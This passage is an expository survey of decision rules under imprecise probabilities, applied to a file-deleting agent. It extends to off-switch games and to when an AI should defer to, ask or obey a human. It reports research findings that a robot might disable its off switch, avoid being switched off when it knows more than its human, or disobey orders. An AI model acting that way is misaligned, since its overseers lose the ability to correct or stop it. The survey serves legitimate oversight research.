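In the credal set, p₁ is at most 1/3 and p₂ is at most 2p₁, or strictly less than 2p₁ when p₁ is 0.2 or lower. The set therefore excludes the point p₁ = 0.2, p₂ = 0.4, where all three options are worth 0.2. Everywhere in the set, either f₁ or f₂ is better than g, so g is not E-admissible. But no lottery over f₁ and f₂ is better than g throughout the set. Any lottery that gives f₂ a positive probability is worth less than g at some weightings with p₁ below 0.2, and f₁ alone only ties with g on the boundary p₂ =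 2p₁ where p₁ is above 0.2. Maximality therefore keeps g even when the agent can randomise.

Adding the missing point to the credal set makes g E-admissible but does not change which actions are maximal, because pairwise comparisons give the same results for both sets. Γ-maximin is less sensitive still, since adding the boundary to any open credal set leaves its result unchanged. These differences would rarely matter to a designer, who can usually include the endpoints of a range.

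### Refusing a sure gain

Schervish and colleagues also show that Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all protect an agent from a sure loss. If one of these rules requires the agent to choose each of several bets over not betting, those bets together cannot lose money in every state. Elga objects that an agent can follow a permissive rule and still pass up a sure gain.

Someone offers an agent two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other. The agent knows that both are coming, and its opinion about H does not change between them.

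- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees $5. An agent with a precise probability for H accepts A if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so it always accepts at least one. If its probabilities for H instead range from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected value under some of them and a negative one under others. Maximality and E-admissibility then make each bet optional, and the agent may refuse both. It could also refuse both if its probabilities ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, as they do for the files.

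Elga considers it irrational to refuse both bets and concludes that a perfectly rational agent has precise probabilities. An agent could avoid the problem by betting according to the midpoint of its range, here 45%. But Elga finds it strange that evidence too weak to fix a probability should fix exact betting odds. Levi accepted that an agent may refuse both bets. On his view, an agent need not use the same probability distribution in two separate decisions.

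Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga's reasoning evaluates each bet as if the other did not exist. An agent that knows about both should consider what it will do about B when it decides on A. Under Γ-maximin, an agent offered either bet alone refuses it, because A has a lower expectation of −5 and B has one of −7.5. But if the agent already holds A and counts its total winnings, adding B turns a lower expectation of −5 into a sure gain of 5. An agent that looks ahead can see this, so it accepts A and then B.

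That may explain why Elga includes Gilboa and Schmeidler's version of the rule among those that permit refusing both bets, while a *Summary* of Andreas Mogensen's working paper *Maximal Cluelessness* says that Γ-maximin does not have this problem. Sahlin and Weirich also defend the rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*.

An agent that uses maximality can look ahead and still refuse both bets, because it may refuse A if it expects to refuse B whatever happens. To avoid this, it has to compare whole plans, since accepting both bets is worth 5 more than refusing both under every probability for H. Chandler proposes a slightly weaker principle than Elga's and proves that at least one well-known rule for imprecise probabilities satisfies it, although the most permissive rules do not. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions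 are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

The objection matters for an agent that handles many jobs with the same intended goal. In the earlier example with two jobs, maximality permits Leave and Trim, although Delete and Purge together do better under either goal. The agent can avoid this loss by comparing whole plans, but only if it knows which jobs are coming or at least remembers what it did in the earlier ones.

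### Do the rules permit too much?

Even in a single decision, a permissive rule can permit an action that seems clearly bad. In Bradley's example, one bet is on a single toss landing heads, and the other is on ten heads in a row, with a sure penny added. If the coin is fair, the bet on one toss is worth 50p and the bet on ten is worth about 1p. But if the coin always lands tails or always lands heads, the bet on ten is better by a penny. When the coin's bias could be anything, both maximality and E-admissibility permit the bet on ten, and Γ-maximin requires it, because it guarantees a penny and the other bet guarantees nothing. Regret over weightings sensibly favours the bet on one toss, which can fall short by at most a penny, while the bet on ten can fall short by about 69p.

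Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that, under maximality, someone choosing only between a charity that prevents malaria and one that grants wishes to ill children may support either, because nobody can rule out that saving lives has bad effects in the distant future. Mogensen does not take this as a reason to doubt the malaria charity. In a comment on the *Summary*, Mogensen was more inclined to think that maximality makes what is permissible depend too much on probability distributions that give weight to such effects.

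Some critics trace the problem to the edges of the credal set. When maximality compares two actions, only the two ends of the range for p matter. If p runs from 0.41 to 0.7, Delete beats Leave over about 98% of that range, by as much as 3.4, while Leave's largest advantage is 0.08. Maximality still permits both. If the range starts at 0.42 instead, maximality requires Delete, and few designers could justify choosing one starting figure over the other.

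Critics have suggested ignoring a small margin at each end of the range. That would resolve this case, but the designer would have to choose the size of the margin, and the verdict would then change abruptly at the new edge. The 98% figure supports Delete only if every value of p in the range is about equally plausible, and the designer used a range to avoid claims of that kind. A designer who thinks the values near 0.41 are implausible can leave them out, or use a rule that gives them less weight, such as smooth ambiguity aversion.

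Bradley responds by treating maximality as only a necessary condition for a reasonable choice, and an action that meets it may still be a poor one. Bradley finds a fault in each of several stricter rules, so there may be no rule that both respects the limits of the evidence and permits only reasonable choices.

### Ways to finish the choice

The agent still has to do something with the files. The economist Truman Bewley proposed an inertia assumption, under which people keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every probability distribution they consider plausible. Neither Delete nor Archive beats Leave throughout the range from 0.3 to 0.7, so the agent leaves the files alone.

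Inertia, or keeping to the status quo, is an attractive default when some of the alternatives are irreversible, but the agent has to know what the status quo is. If a company already runs a nightly program that deletes old files unless something stops it, keeping to the status quo means letting the program delete them. Inertia also leads the agent to refuse both of Elga's bets if it considers them separately.

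The agent could instead apply a second rule to the actions that survive the first. Levi allowed the agent to choose among the E-admissible actions by their worst expected value. For the files, this selects Leave, whereas regret over weightings selects Delete, so the final action depends on the second rule. Applying Γ-maximin after maximality gives the same result as applying Γ-maximin alone, because Γ-maximin never chooses an action that maximality rejects.

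After E-admissibility, the first step can change the result, and Bradley shows that it can do so in an unwelcome way. Consider three bets on a coin of unknown bias:

- t pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails.
- u pays £3 either way.
- v loses £1 on heads and pays £8 on tails.

When only t and u are available, both are E-admissible, and the agent chooses u because its worst case is better. When v is also available, u is no longer best under any probability, so E-admissibility rules it out, and the agent chooses t over v. Adding v, a bet the agent turns down, therefore switches its choice from the safe bet u to the risky bet t.

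In *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty*, Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) propose a shortlist of at most k options, for use when a person or a second program can inspect only a few. They choose the list to limit how much the agent could lose by leaving out the other options. In the simpler of their two versions, the agent picks an option from the list, and an adversary then picks the omitted option and the weighting that make the agent regret its pick most. The best list minimizes this regret.

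With room for one action, the method is the same as minimising regret over weightings, so the list contains Delete. With room for two, the agent compares what it could lose by omitting each action:

| Omitted action | Best substitute on the list | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Delete | 0.2 |
| Leave | Archive | 1.2 |
| Delete | Archive | 2.2 |

The list is therefore Delete and Leave, the same pair that E-admissibility keeps. The agent cannot always find the best longer list by adding to the best shorter one. In a five-option example from Nakharutai and colleagues, the best list of one is a compromise that does moderately well in every state, and the best list of two replaces it with two more specialised options.

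In the second version, the adversary first names an omitted option, and the agent then chooses the best substitute from its list. Both versions always include at least one maximal action, but the first more often adds actions that are not maximal. In an example with six options, two of them maximal, the first version returns a third option when the list has room for it, while the second returns only the two maximal ones. The second version generally takes much more computation, though the amount stays limited when the list is short.

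A shortlist also leaves out options that its user might prefer. An engineer who saw only Delete and Leave might have preferred to archive the files, for reasons that are not in the table.

Finally, the agent can refer the choice to a person when several actions survive. But the surviving actions may not include the one that person would choose. If p runs from 0.5 to 0.7, only Delete survives maximality, so the agent would delete the files without asking, even though an engineer who knows that the goal was "remove what nobody uses" would choose Leave. A person who knows the goal needs to see the best action under each goal that training left open, even if the agent's weightings rule some of those actions out.

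## When the agent should hand the choice to a person

So far, the agent has used the rules to choose only among its own actions. If an engineer is available, the agent can also defer the choice to them. Deferring has a score under each goal, which depends on how well the engineer chooses, so the agent can use the same rules to compare it with Delete, Archive and Leave.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the choice as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

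Acting at once is worth E[U]. If the human allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never worse than acting or switching off, because max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0 whatever U turns out to be. The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }.

The first term is the gain the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the loss it would risk by acting. Both terms are positive if U could be either positive or negative, so even a robot that is 99% sure of its action has some reason to wait.

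Suppose the storage agent proposes to delete the files, and they stay if the engineer refuses. U is then 10 − 3 = 7 under "free up space" and 0 − 5 = −5 under "remove what nobody uses". At p = 0.5, the two terms are 3.5 and 2.5, so asking an engineer who never errs scores 2.5 points more than the agent's own best choice.

Deferring to such an engineer is the best choice under the averaging, worst-case and regret rules. It scores 10 under one goal and 5 under the other, the best score in the table for each goal, so it has no regret under either. It also beats each of the agent's own actions under every weighting from 0.3 to 0.7, so it is the only option that maximality allows. Only interval dominance does not settle the choice, because the weighted score for deferring could be as low as 6.5 and the score for deleting could be as high as 7.

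*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that an agent might still not defer, either because it does not value learning or because it is not certain to learn what people prefer. The second reason matters more for these rules, since they favour deferring whenever the person's choice is sure to match the intended goal.

### Why the person's errors create a threshold

The human's decision is useful to the robot only because it depends on U, the action's value to the human. If lightning switched the robot off with some fixed probability, waiting would be worth a fraction of E[U], which is never more than the better of acting immediately and switching itself off. Most people's decisions do depend on U, but not always reliably enough to make waiting worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and should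 not let the toddler switch it off.

Suppose the proposed action would gain g with probability p and lose l otherwise, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. Compared with acting at once, deferring avoids an expected loss of (1 − p)l(1 − e) and gives up an expected gain of pge. It is therefore better than acting when

e / (1 − e) < (1 − p)l / (pg).

For the files at p = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.5/3.5, so e must be below 5/12, or about 0.42. At p = 0.9, e must be below about 0.07, and an agent that is certain of the goal will not defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes.

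Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the human allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more errors. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions respond strongly to U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

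In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. The model treats the off switch as the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

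People may also err most often in the cases the agent refers to them. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow AI advice least when it would help most. Himmelreich concludes that people who recognise this limitation should commit in advance to defer to the AI. This argument is most convincing when the system knows the relevant facts better than its user, and less so when the question is what the user wanted.

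### The thresholds for each rule

Suppose the engineer picks the wrong one of Delete and Leave with probability e, whichever goal is correct. Deferring then scores 10(1 − e) + 3e = 10 − 7e under "free up space" and 5(1 − e) = 5 − 5e under "remove what nobody uses". With weight p on the first goal, its expected value is

p(10 − 7e) + (1 − p)(5 − 5e) = 5 + 5p − (5 + 2p)e.

This increases with p, so between p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 it is lowest at p = 0.3, where it equals 6.5 − 5.6e. The regret is 7e under the first goal and 5e under the second, so the largest regret is 7e.

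| Rule | Best action without deferring | Condition for deferring | Threshold for e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging at p = 0.5 | Delete, worth 5 | 7.5 − 6e > 5 | 0.42 |
| Worst-case rule | Leave, guaranteed 3.6 | 6.5 − 5.6e > 3.6 | 0.52 |
| Regret rule | Archive, largest regret 4 | 7e < 4 | 0.57 |

Under maximality, the agent has to defer only if deferring beats each of its own actions under every weighting in the range. Delete is the hardest action to beat, and it does best at p = 0.7, where it is worth 7 and deferring is worth 8.5 − 6.4e. Deferring wins there if e is below 1.5/6.4, or about 0.23. The agent may still defer at higher values of e unless a single action beats deferring throughout the range. As e rises, Archive is the first action to do so. At p = 0.3, Archive is worth 3.2, and deferring is at least as good if e is at most 3.3/5.6, or about 0.59. When e is between about 0.23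 and 0.59, the agent may therefore defer or act for itself.

The worst-case and regret rules defer to an engineer who is wrong more than half the time only because the engineer serves as a source of randomness. At e = 0.5, deferring has the same expected scores as a fair coin toss between Delete and Leave, with a lower expectation of 3.7 and a largest regret of 3.5. Both are better than anything the agent can achieve with a single action. An agent that can toss its own coin has no reason to defer when e is above 0.5, and E-admissibility does not permit it to.

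The rules also differ at error rates below one half. If the engineer errs 45% of the time, the averaging agent deletes the files, while agents using the worst-case and regret rules hand the choice over. A designer who wants an agent that defers readily has some reason to prefer the more cautious rules. But the thresholds depend on the scores and weightings, and a wrong prior can stop an agent from deferring, as a later section discusses.

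### Learning from a person's choices before deferring

In the off-switch game, the robot's beliefs about U are given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues instead have the robot learn them from a message listing the person's choices between pairs of actions. They treat the problem as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and the other acts on a message about it.

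The agent estimates the value of each action with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. It then compares a new action x with the status quo o, and can carry out x, do nothing or defer to a person. The person compares the two values with random noise added to each, so they make more mistakes when the values are close.

Let d be the agent's estimate of how much better x is than o, q the standard deviation of that difference, and σ the standard deviation of the noise in each of the person's valuations. With s = √(q² + 2σ²), deferring is better than doing nothing by

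d Φ(d/s) + (q²/s) φ(d/s),

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. The agent should defer if this is at least as large as both d and 0. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish four cases:

- If the person never errs and the agent is certain, deferring ties with the better of acting and doing nothing.
- If the person sometimes errs and the agent is certain, deferring is never optimal, because it sometimes replaces the better action with the worse one.
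- If the person never errs and the agent is uncertain, deferring is always optimal, because the average of the larger value is at least as large as either average.
- If the person sometimes errs and the agent is uncertain, the answer depends on the formula.

For example, when d = 1 and σ = 1, deferring is worth about 1.26 more than doing nothing if q is 2, so the agent defers. If q is 1, deferring is worth only about 0.91 more, so the agent acts.

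An agent whose model produces only a single best estimate treats that estimate as certain, so it will never defer to a person who sometimes errs, however poor the estimate is. Benavoli and colleagues checked this by comparing four ways of learning from preferences in 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly drawn set of values and 30 noisy preferences. The method that produced only a best estimate, which they equate with an ordinary neural network, never deferred. The three that tracked uncertainty differed little from one another, although some needed much less computation. The simulated people made exactly the kind of error that the agent assumed, so the test does not show how well these methods would handle real people's mistakes.

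Deferring also takes the person's time. If this carries any penalty, an agent that is certain of the goal will not defer even to someone who never errs, because deferring could at best tie with acting on its own. An agent that is uncertain of the goal defers if the expected benefit exceeds the penalty. In the files example, a penalty of 1 point lowers the thresholds for e to 0.25 for averaging, 0.34 for the worst-case rule and 0.43 for the regret rule. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the penalty applies to the person's messages to the agent, including the reply to a deferred choice. They conclude that people who value their supervisory role should not penalise sending those messages.

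*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) treats the burden of making a request separately from the burden of reviewing it. A request that leads to a correction is worthwhile only if the correction's benefit exceeds both burdens combined. If the agent asks only when its private information suggests a problem, the person can infer the problem from the request. If the agent also asks in harmless cases, the person cannot tell which requests signal a problem and has to respond to all of them in the same way.

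### When people must rank options they cannot compare

Even a person with consistent values may appear to make errors. Benavoli and colleagues consider someone who has two aims and no fixed way to trade one off against the other. If this person has to choose between two options, the weight they give each aim varies from one occasion to the next.

Suppose the engineer wants both to free space and to keep files that people use, and the table's two columns show how much they value each action for each aim. Deleting is 7 points better than leaving on the first aim and 5 points worse on the second. If the engineer puts weight w on the first aim and 1 − w on the second, they prefer Delete when 7w − 5(1 − w) > 0, or w > 5/12. If w averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the engineer picks Delete about 80% of the time and Leave otherwise.

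An agent that assumes the engineer has a single fixed set of values will interpret the engineer's reversals as mistakes, and so have less reason to defer. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will never defer. But the engineer would never reverse a choice if one option were better on both aims. The apparent mistakes occur only when the aims conflict, which is also when the engineer's judgement is most useful.

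Benavoli and colleagues note that developers usually collect preference data for language models by making people choose between two answers, with no option to call them incomparable. They propose adding that option and having the agent learn several value functions instead of one. They prove that deferring to a person with consistent values is then never dominated. This is weaker than the earlier result that deferring is always optimal, because an undominated action is permissible but not necessarily optimal. When the aims conflict, the agent may be unable to rank deferring against acting, and it still needs a way to choose between them.

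This kind of incompleteness describes the person's values, whereas a credal set describes the agent's opinion about the goal. Benavoli and colleagues, replying to critics who favour sets of probabilities for the agent, argue that an agent can use ordinary Bayesian learning to discover that a person's preferences are incomplete.

### When the agent knows something the person does not

A person can also choose badly because they lack information. Suppose the engineer wants to delete only files that nobody uses, but does not know that people open these every day. If the agent just asks for permission to delete old files, the engineer will probably agree.

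*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies this problem when the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. An AI can always defer to a perfectly rational human who knows everything relevant. But if the AI knows something the human doesn't, its best policy may be to avoid being switched off, even when the human is perfectly rational. A fully informed AI never needs to defer.

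One remedy is for the agent to report what it knows when it hands over the choice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that more communication never lowers the payoff the human and the AI can expect to achieve together, but that a limited amount of communication can make the AI defer less. Designers therefore cannot assume that better communication will always make an agent more willing to accept a veto. In the case of the files, the agent can at least report that people still open them, which is why the two goals conflict.

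*The Oversight Game* (2025) instead has the agent learn from rewards when to act and when to ask for oversight. Its model includes the off-switch game as a special case, but the agent's willingness to ask comes from the rewards and does not require uncertainty about the goal.

### The cost of obedience

Deferring outright means accepting whatever the person decides. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step, treats it as evidence about the person's preferences, and may disobey it. The paper defines the robot's *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it expects from making its own choice rather than following the order.

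The best robot in this model chooses the action with the highest value under its average estimate of the person's preferences. Its expected performance is never worse than that of a robot that always obeys, and the two behave identically only if the person always gives the best order. In the long run, the best robot follows an order only when that order is optimal. In simulations, its advantage over the obedient robot was eventually larger with people who made more mistakes, but took longer to appear because their orders were less informative.

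In the files example, suppose an engineer with error rate e orders an averaging agent at p = 0.5 to leave the files. By Bayes' rule, the agent now gives "free up space" a weight of e, so it obeys if e is below 5/12. This matches the earlier threshold for deferring, because deferring is worthwhile only if the agent would still want to follow the order after hearing it.

The case for disobedience depends on the robot having a good model of what people might want. Milli and colleagues varied the number of features the robot used to describe its options. A robot missing features that people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. When a designer lists goal hypotheses, including too many is therefore safer than including too few.

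Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. The robot estimates the preferences that would make the person's orders most probable. If its model is adequate, an estimate based on a single order should nearly always lead it to follow that order. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often this happens. If it happens too rarely, the robot keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when none were. The researchers recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

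### Handing unfamiliar choices to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines worst-case planning with a mentor who can take over at any step. The agent assigns probabilities to *world-models*, which predict what it will observe and what reward it will receive. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. That reward is the pessimistic value.

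To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to how probable it thinks they are. It then calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were correct. The agent defers if this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E that is not too complex for the models to detect, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

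1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior weight of a particular world-model. This model matches the true one until E happens, and after that it gives no reward ever again. Nothing the agent observes before E can count against the model, so it never loses weight relative to the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set the agent plans for, and any action that causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers. With w = 0.01 and β = 0.9999, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99%.

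Deleting files that people use every day could be such an event. The designers would not need to describe it in advance, but they would need a mentor who would not delete the files. The theorem also applies to unprecedented events that people would welcome. Since the agent defers to the mentor less and less often, it may leave beneficial new actions untried.

The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The true environment and the mentor's policy must be among the models the agent considers, and every reward it receives must exceed some fixed positive amount. The full calculation is intractable, and the performance results do not establish when the agent will match its mentor. The agent also observes the true reward as it works, whereas an agent choosing between goals that all fit its training does not, so it has less reason to stop deferring over time.

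### Noticing that a choice needs a person

All these methods require the agent to recognise when it should defer. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in the coin game described earlier, in which an agent learns to run to the right-hand end of a level instead of collecting the coin. They let the agent hand individual moves to an expert, a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places.

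Each method ran on 1,000 levels. Five versions of the agent asked for help when their probabilities for the next move showed enough uncertainty. All five collected the coin more often than an agent with no help, but they usually asked at the far right wall, after passing the coin. A detector trained to notice unusual scenes did better, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene.

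Asking the expert for help at random moments worked about as well as the detector and significantly better than the five uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests brought in the expert earlier, before the agent had made a mistake.

To find out what the agent was missing, two further systems were trained on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The first received the screen as input, and it called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal representation. It called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. The agent apparently did not represent the coin at all.

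This is a serious problem for the thresholds calculated above, which assume that the agent knows its candidate goals conflict. An agent that has not learned to represent what its designers cared about has no uncertainty to act on. The experiment used a small game and an agent trained from scratch, so it does not show how often more capable systems have this problem. Still, it suggests that designers should not rely on an agent's uncertainty alone to trigger human review.

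### When a person should delegate to the agent

An agent may fail to notice that it should defer, so people also need to decide which choices to give it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) analyses that decision by considering how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's, and its *reach*, meaning the options it can find or use.

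Delegating every possible decision to an agent requires a great deal of trust. If the agent shares the person's values, the person must accept all its expectations, so that on learning that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the person expects the same. If the agent's values may differ, then under some further assumptions, its preferences must match those the person would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and values.

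Delegating a limited set of decisions requires much less. Suppose a person thinks there is an even chance of rain and will have to accept or refuse a bet on it. The person knows that the agent gives rain a probability of 60% when it is certain to rain and 40% when it is certain not to. The person should let the agent decide, whatever the price of the bet, because its choices are never worse on average than the person's own uninformed ones. This holds even though the agent is too cautious and may refuse a bet that the person would accept if they knew its forecast.

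Accuracy does not always make up for different values. In another example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Opening it every time earns her an average of 2. Bob can rule out one of the amounts before deciding, but he is equally likely to value each amount at 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. Bob's choices earn Alice about 1.92 on average, so she does slightly better by not delegating.

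Whether to delegate can depend on the options each party has. In a third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob has access to those three and two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages about 0.67 alone and 1.9 by delegating, so she would still benefit if Bob kept up to 1.2 as a fee. Extra options can also make delegation worse if they are harmful.

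Herrmann and colleagues assume that people and agents both maximise expected utility, which real AI systems may not do. Even so, the distinction between general and limited delegation is useful for the storage agent. The engineer can let it clear files that nobody has opened, because deleting those serves both goals. The goals conflict over files still in use, so the engineer can require approval before the agent deletes them, however confident it is.

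## When the agent should ask or learn before acting

An agent that asks, unlike one that defers, can ignore an answer it has reason to doubt. If the engineer is wrong 45% of the time, an averaging agent at p = 0.5 expects 4.8 points from deferring and 5 from deleting the files straight away. If the agent asks, either answer leaves p above 5/12, so it deletes the files anyway and still expects 5, losing only a little time.

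### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of an averaging agent's choice. As Torsell (2024) describes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson published a forerunner of the argument in 1931.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give a short proof. Suppose the agent will learn which of several facts E is true. Its expected score is

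- without the information: max over a of Σ P(E) × (expected score of a given E)
- with the information: Σ P(E) × max over a of (expected score of a given E)

Without the information, the agent must pick one action for all cases. With it, the agent can still pick that action every time or choose differently in some cases, so its expected score is at least as high. The score is higher if learning some fact would make the agent switch to a better action. In the earlier example of waiting a day, knowing the goal raises the expected score for the files from 5 to 7.5 at p = 0.5.

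Information is free in this sense if getting it doesn't change the available actions or their scores. Learning the murderer's name before you read a detective novel isn't free, because it spoils the book. An agent's questions are rarely free either, because they take up someone's time.

The theorem concerns what the agent can expect before it learns anything, and what it then learns may be bad news. In one of Bradley and Steele's examples, a bet wins 3 if a marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The marble is equally likely to come from an urn of black marbles or an urn of white ones. Betting without knowing the urn wins 1 on average. Finding out first, and betting only if the urn is black, raises the average to 1.5, but half the time the agent learns that it cannot win.

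### The highest fee each rule will pay

Suppose the engineer always answers truthfully, but asking lowers the agent's score by f points under either goal. An agent that asks then scores 10 − f under "free up space" and 5 − f under "remove what nobody uses".

| Rule | Best action without asking | Result of asking | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging at p = 0.5 | Delete, worth 5 | worth 7.5 − f | 2.5 |
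| Worst-case rule | Leave, guaranteed 3.6 | guaranteed 6.5 − f | 2.9 |
| Regret rule | Archive, largest regret 4 | largest regret f | 4 |

These figures assume that the answer arrives before the agent does anything irreversible.

Under maximality, as with deferring, the agent must ask if asking beats Delete at p = 0.7. Delete is worth 7 there and asking is worth 8.5 − f, so the agent must ask if the fee f is below 1.5. At higher fees it may still ask until some action beats asking throughout the range, which Delete does once the fee exceeds 3.5.

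E-admissibility puts a lower cap on what the agent may give up for the answer. For an agent with a single weighting, the answer is worth 7p if p is below 5/12 and 5 − 5p if p is above. Its value is highest at p = 5/12, where Delete and Leave tie. The answer is worth 35/12 there, or about 2.92, so the agent may give up at most that much.

The regret rule's limit of 4 on the fee for asking is hard to defend, because the answer is worth at most 2.92 under any weighting. The limit is this high because the best single action without asking, archiving the files, has a largest regret of 4. If the agent can randomise between Delete and Leave, it can reduce its largest expected regret to 2.92 without asking, and the limit falls to the same figure. Randomising also lowers the worst-case rule's limit, from 2.9 to about 2.3.

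### Information that leaves the agent less certain

Good's theorem assumes a single weighting. If the agent has a set of weightings, new information can make it less certain about the goal, whatever that information turns out to be. Statisticians call this *dilation*. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines it as an update after which the new range of probabilities for an event contains the old one, whatever the agent observes.

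Suppose the agent has good grounds for setting p at exactly 0.5, perhaps because half of all similar companies wanted each goal. It then finds an unsigned note that names one of the two goals, and it has no idea whether the writer knew the answer, guessed or got it backwards. Let α be the probability that the note names "free up space" if that is the goal, and β the probability that it names "free up space" if the goal is "remove what nobody uses". After the agent reads a note that names "free up space", Bayes' rule gives

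p = 0.5α / (0.5α + 0.5β) = α / (α + β).

p becomes 1 if α is 1 and β is 0, and it becomes 0 if α is 0 and β is 1. The agent knew p exactly before it read the note, but it cannot rule out any values of α and β, so p could now be anything from 0 to 1. A note that names the other goal has the same effect.

The problem comes from the note's unknown reliability. If the agent starts with p between 0.3 and 0.7 and gets an answer that it knows is right 90% of the time, the range narrows to between 0.79 and 0.95 or between 0.05 and 0.21, depending on the answer. But if the designer starts the agent with the widest possible range, from 0 to 1, no fallible answer can narrow it. An answer that is right 99% of the time multiplies the odds on the goal it favors by 99, which still leaves every value between 0 and 1 possible.

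Some theorists see dilation as a fault in the model. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) suggests that the original probability was too precise, the later range is too wide, or both. Bradley and Steele do not think dilation is a good reason to change how an agent updates. In the example, p = 0.5 was an average over notes that point the right way and notes that point the wrong way. That average no longer applies once the agent has read one particular note.

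### Paying not to know

Dilation is more troublesome when the agent has to act on the result. Before it reads the note, an agent that follows the worst-case rule would delete the files, because Delete is worth 5 at p = 0.5. After it reads the note, p could be anything, so the agent compares only the actions' worst scores, as it would under Wald's rule, and leaves the files, which is worth only 4 at p = 0.5. An agent that foresees this will give up as much as 1 point to avoid reading the note.

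An agent that minimises regret over weightings has a similar loss, because the note makes it switch from Delete to Archive, which is also worth 4 at p = 0.5. An agent that minimises regret over goals uses no weightings, so it archives the files with or without the note.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1988 that an agent may give something up to avoid information even without dilation. His argument applies to any rule that ranks all the options but can reverse the order of two of them when the agent mixes each with the same third option. The worst-case rule does this, as the discussion of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms showed.

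For the files, let p range from 0.3 to 0.7 again, and suppose the agent's options depend on a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent can delete the files or leave them, and if it lands tails, the files stay where they are.

An agent that sees the coin land heads leaves the files, so the files stay whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the lower expectation is 3.6. If the agent must give its instructions before the toss, it prefers to delete on heads, because that mixture has a lower expectation of 3.7. It would therefore accept a loss of up to 0.1 to choose before it sees the coin, although the coin is unrelated to the goal.

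Maximality and E-admissibility avoid the most severe form of this problem because they do not rank every pair of options. Under maximality, all three actions are permissible after the agent reads the note, so it cannot predict which one it will take. If the note is perfectly reliable, the agent's later choices could average anything from 1.5 to 7.5. Not reading the note is worth 5, which is within that range, so the rule permits the agent either to read it or to pay a small fee to avoid it.

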